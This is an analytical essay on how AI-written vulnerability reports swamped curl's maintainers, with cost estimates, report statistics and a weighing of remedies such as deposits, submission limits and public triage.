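Each report occupied three or four members of curl's security team for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. One report in 20 described a genuine vulnerability, so finding one took 30 to 240 hours of checking. At $50 an hour, that is $1,500 to $12,000, and even the low end is more than the average reward. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could use up all of that time.

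By contrast, if an AI-written report costs a dollar to produce and a genuine one earns $1,100, the sender profits on average whenever the chance of being right is better than one in 1,100. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes curl's conclusion that the rewards created "too strong incentives" to invent flaws. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the programme would stop on January 31, 2026.

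### Better reports, more checking

Curl also stopped taking reports through HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, but returned on March 1, still without rewards. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) said that slop was no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports were genuine vulnerabilities. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg in *The pressure* as saying that more than one report a day was arriving, double the 2025 rate.

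| | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 2 | More than 7 |
| Share that were genuine vulnerabilities | 5% | 15–16% |
| Hours of checking per genuine vulnerability | 30 to 240 | 10 to 80 |
| Hours of checking per week | 3 to 24 | 10 to 84 or more |

*Hours calculated with the same time per report in both periods.*

Finding a vulnerability came to cost about a third as much, but the maintainers' total work more than tripled because many more reports arrived. The table probably understates the increase. According to Stenberg's slides, better reports take longer to assess because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

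Better AI seems to be the main reason that reports improved after curl ended its bounty. When someone asked what had changed in March, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". People from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend in an informal poll. Ending the bounty may have discouraged some people who were only after money, but curl's decision can't explain what happened at other projects.

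By autumn, the problem was reports that were correct but unimportant. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that arrived in one email from an Anthropic scanning service curl had signed up for. Each report came with a reproducer, code that triggers the reported flaw.

| Maintainers' verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Genuine vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
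| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report recommended a patch that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The other figures resemble those for Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems, where most of the technically correct proofs were not useful. The maintainers checked 1.1 reports for each one that found a real problem, which 91% did, but nine for each one that found a vulnerability. Curl had also raised its standard for a minor vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

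Many such flaws depend on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, but the maintainers still can't ignore them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that if curl refuses to list a genuine vulnerability in the public catalogue of known flaws, someone can appeal and another body will list it. Stenberg (2026) points out in *ignore the slop* that a real flaw is just as dangerous to users if an AI found it.

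### Moving the cost back to the sender

A refundable deposit would make careless senders pay. Suppose a sender pays a deposit F, which curl keeps if it rejects the report. If writing a report costs c and a confirmed one earns A, sending it is profitable when the chance of success exceeds

(F + c)/(F + A).

With a cost of $1 and a reward of $1,100, a $100 deposit would raise this threshold from one in 1,100 to about one in 12. That would have made most slop unprofitable. But Stenberg thought a fee would be hostile in an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to handle the money.

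Now that there is no reward, a deposit would also deter useful senders. If credit for a discovery is worth $200 to a researcher, a $100 deposit makes a report worthwhile only if it has at least a one in three chance of success, about twice the share of reports that curl was confirming in spring 2026. The project could return deposits for ordinary bugs too, but then the deposit would hardly reduce the number of reports. Anthropic would have lost $400 of the $4,500 it deposited at $100 per report, and the maintainers would still have had 41 real problems to deal with.

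Reputation is a weaker deterrent. HackerOne lowers a user's score when a project rejects a report, but the penalty is tiny because the sender can easily open a new account. Banning accounts fails for the same reason. Curl also asked senders to declare whether they had used AI. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Even an effective ban on AI would have been a mistake. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of December 13, 2025, when slop was still arriving, that people had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication.

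Limiting the number of open submissions requires no judgement about their quality. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of October 24, 2026 that curl now allows each contributor only two open pull requests (proposed changes to the code), partly because some people seemed not to understand what their AI agents had written. Extending this limit to security reports wouldn't stop someone with many accounts, but it would work on a company that reports under its own name. With a limit of five reports at a time, Anthropic would have had to decide which of its 45 findings mattered most. Its scanner could do this to some extent, since the only finding it rated above low severity was among the five that curl confirmed. A serious flaw could still wait in the queue behind trivial ones, so a limit would need an exception for severe cases.

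Requiring a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the flaw, is the best defence against invented reports. A machine can run the demonstration and reject the report if nothing happens, much as Lean rejects a proof with a gap. Producing a demonstration used to take a researcher a lot of work, which discouraged careless reports. Stenberg says that it now takes "just a prompt or two", so the requirement still filters out false claims but takes the sender little work to meet. A demonstration also can't show whether the flaw matters. All 45 of Anthropic's reports included one, and people still had to decide which flaws were security risks.

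Senders could take on some of the remaining work with fairly little effort. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines, and curl now asks people in its disclosure policy to explain problems briefly in their own words. If a summary takes the sender ten minutes to write and saves four maintainers ten minutes each, it saves half an hour overall. Requiring a patch would help less. Some of the patches that came with Anthropic's reports were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to write the fix themselves.

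Since October 26, 2026, curl has instead handled reports of low or medium severity on a public site, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg expects this to spread the work over more people rather than reduce it. The policy also moves some of the risk to curl's users, because attackers can read about a flaw before a fix is available. Over 90% of reports in recent years were below high severity, so the policy covers most reports while keeping the most dangerous flaws private.

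Curl has also tried making its users pay. *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports during July 2026, except under paid support contracts. Users without a contract bore the risk that a serious flaw would not reach the maintainers until August. Charging users makes sense because they benefit from the checking, whoever sent the report. But a fix for a paying customer also protects everyone who uses curl for free, so each user has a reason to let somebody else pay.
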